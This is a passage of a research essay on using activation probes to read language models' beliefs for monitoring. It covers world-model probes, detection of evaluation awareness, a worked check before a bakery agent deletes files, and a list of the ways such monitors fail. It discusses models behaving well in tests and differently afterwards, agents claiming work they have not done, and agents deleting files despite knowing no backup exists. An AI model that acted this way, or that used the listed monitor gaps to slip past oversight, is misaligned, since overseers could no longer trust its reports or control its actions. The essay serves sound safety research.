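The probes still recovered most of what the text said when the model's answers became misleading, but they were less reliable at recovering all of it. On the ordinary short stories, they recovered exactly the right six propositions 55% of the time, although the model answered everything correctly for 93% of the stories. A monitor that compared all six with a record would therefore raise a false alarm on many stories that the model had understood. For the model trained to answer wrongly, the probes got all six right in 9% of cases.

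In the last two rows of the table, the model's internal picture was mostly right and its answers were wrong. To detect a flawed world model, a probe has to report the wrong picture when the model has one. The team's test of gender bias comes closer to this. A text might establish that a nurse is male and a chief executive is female, and the model might still answer that the executive is male. The model's answers and the probes were both less accurate on such texts than on ones that fit the stereotype, but the probes were much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model builds its picture and how it answers questions about it. However, when a probe connects the executive with "male", the model may actually represent the executive as male, or the probe may have misread the model's picture.

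*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a related subspace for connections and applies it to the same nurse-and-executive example. The subspace's position varies between texts in a consistent way. Feng and colleagues' similarity score did not clearly separate the second person from the third in a text about three people, so their version may be too noisy for an agent tracking dozens of files.

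Facts that change are harder to read from a model's activations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts in which objects are moved in and out of boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes could not find a consistent record of all the boxes' contents in the final token's activations. A monitor that reads only the latest token might therefore miss beliefs that the model works out only when it needs them. Ravulapalli and colleagues' probes, which recovered some correct answers when the model answered incorrectly, had similar trouble when instructions were replaced.

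### Does the model think this is a test?

Researchers have put far more work into detecting whether a model believes it is being tested than into its other beliefs about its situation. They worry that a model could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. But an honest model can also believe it is being tested, and that belief can be true or false. A probe for this belief could therefore also catch a model that mistakes a real system for an exercise.

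Models that believe they are being tested often don't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's tests of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

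Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained difference-of-means probes on Llama 3.3 70B. For one of six training sets, they asked whether the model was being evaluated and contrasted the activations for "Yes" with those for "No". They trained a probe at each of the 80 layers and kept the best layer for each set. The six selected probes distinguished questions labelled as coming from testing from those labelled as coming from real use with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.83. The probe they chose for further work scored 0.82, compared with 0.58 for prompt length and 0.52 for a random direction. They picked the layers using the same questions, so the probes' scores are probably somewhat too high.

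That probe also tended to misclassify real users' maths questions as tests when they looked like benchmark problems. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this confusion by varying purpose and format separately. She trained one probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the standard way, with benchmark questions as tests and ordinary chat as real use, and another on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

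| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test in conversational format | 0% | 100% |
| Real use in conversational format | 0% | 0% |
| Real use rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the format. The second probe did much better, but all its conversational test data came from one dialogue dataset, so it may partly have learned to detect that dataset.

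Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found the same weakness in what models say. They asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.71, and only 0.62 on a dataset that separates format from purpose. After rewrites that pushed the models' own classifications below chance, probes could still distinguish the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.98. The information was in the activations, but the models didn't reliably use it to answer. Only one of 15 correlations between different measures of test awareness was statistically significant.

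How well a probe works also depends on which token it reads. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts for each of six models. For one model, probes on the last token performed near chance in every layer except the first few.

### A label for the belief itself

Most of these probes have the same deeper problem as truth probes. Their labels record whether a prompt came from a test, not whether the model thought it did. A probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would classify a real task as real even when the model had mistaken it for a test, so comparing the probe's output with a log would never reveal the mistake.

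Donnelly and colleagues tried to get a label for a model's belief that it is being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing fictional models that print the symbol § when they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to print the symbol in its answers without discussing tests in its reasoning.

How often the model printed the symbol depended strongly on what the researchers told it. On one set of harmful requests, it printed the symbol 5% of the time by default and 94% of the time when told that it was being evaluated. When told that it wasn't being evaluated, it printed the symbol less than 1% of the time on every dataset in that comparison. When told nothing either way, it printed the symbol mainly in response to prompts that looked like exam questions.

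The team then tested whether detectors built on the original Qwen could predict the symbol before it appeared. Across four datasets, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.66, the best reading from the Jacobian lens 0.72, and the best from an activation oracle 0.63. On one dataset, none of the three clearly beat guessing. The scores might have been higher if the team had built the detectors on the finetuned model, but then the detectors could have learned what the symbol meant. However, the team picked the best of many readings after seeing the results, which would inflate the scores.

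The symbol didn't work as a label for agents. On two sets of tool-use tasks, the model printed it at most 6.3% of the time, even when told it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues think these tasks differed too much from the training prompts.

### Checking a belief before a deletion

Suppose the bakery agent is about to delete old order files to free up space. It has read a message that the recipes' backup succeeded and has mistakenly connected it with the orders. A monitor could catch the mistake as follows:

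1. Just before the deletion, a probe reads the proposition BackedUp(orders) from the agent's activations and gives it a probability q of 0.94.
2. The monitor looks up the orders in the backup service's log. The last backup failed, so the recorded value w is 0.
3. The monitor raises an alarm if |q − w| is above a threshold, say 0.8. The difference is 0.94, so it pauses the deletion and shows the agent the log entry.

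A simpler program could block the deletion of any file without a backup, whatever the agent believes. That would often be safer, since it would also stop an agent that knows there is no backup and tries to delete the files anyway. In that case q might be 0.04, and the belief check would raise no alarm.

Reading an agent's belief is more useful when the recorded fact is harmless in itself. For example, a machine may be online for good reasons, so a rule against internet access would stop legitimate work. An alarm that fires only when the agent believes it is offline while the machine is online would single out the dangerous cases.

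The check can fail in several ways:

- Nobody thought to decode the proposition. The backup may exist while a colleague is still using the files, and a monitor for backups won't notice, just as a probe for temperature won't find the tray of oil.
- The log is wrong. In the July case, neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the machines were online. A monitor that compared the models' beliefs with the test's written specification would have found that they agreed. It would have needed a record of the actual network connections.
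- No log covers the belief. Anthropic's instructions had set no limits on where the models could look, so there was no clear record of which systems were in scope. An approval log has a similar gap if it shows that an account may delete files but not whether the owner wanted these files deleted.
- The agent never formed the belief. It may delete the files without representing anything about backups. Feng and colleagues' word probes can report that they found nothing, but an ordinary yes/no probe always returns a number. Even "nothing found" may only mean that the probe missed the belief.
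- The probe reads the prompt instead of the belief. A model told that it has no internet access will have that statement in its activations whether or not it still accepts it.

### Has anyone tried it on a working agent?

No one seems to have published the full check, from decoded belief to alarm, on an agent doing real work. The nearest study is *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which uses a small grid world with a key and a door. Separate probes read where the agent thinks it is, whether it thinks it has the key, and the state of the door. The researchers multiply the three probabilities to get a belief about the whole situation:

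q(s) ∝ q(position) · q(key) · q(door)

They then rule out impossible situations and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Their main measure compares this belief with the agent's action, but a monitor could also compare it with the true state, which the environment records. The labels are again a problem, because training the probes on the true state may teach them to output where the agent is even when the agent is wrong about it.

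*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) compares agents' beliefs with the facts, but gets those beliefs by asking the agents. The researchers add a yes/no question to the agent's history, correct for any bias the question causes, and get a belief value b that is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". If y is 1 when the true answer is yes and −1 when it is no, the score is y·b. For example, if a drawer is closed and an agent believes with a strength of 0.6 that it is open, the agent scores −0.6. The study found that agents often kept old beliefs after seeing evidence against them. Asking can reveal a sincere error, but it would not resolve a case like that of Mythos 5.

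*MCAIR* (2026) monitors an agent's activations while it runs. A probe estimates the risk that the agent will claim, without support, to have finished something, and gives more weight to the most recent steps. A high estimate prompts the agent to audit its claims. The probe doesn't decode a particular belief or compare the agent's report with its record of actions, so a high estimate would not show whether the agent was lying or had lost track of its work.

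Developers can already read activations from many runs at once, and one of Anthropic's system cards covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. According to noze, Anthropic also used activations in its September analysis of the cybersecurity incidents. The researchers did that analysis after the fact, when they already knew which belief to look for and that the machines had been online.
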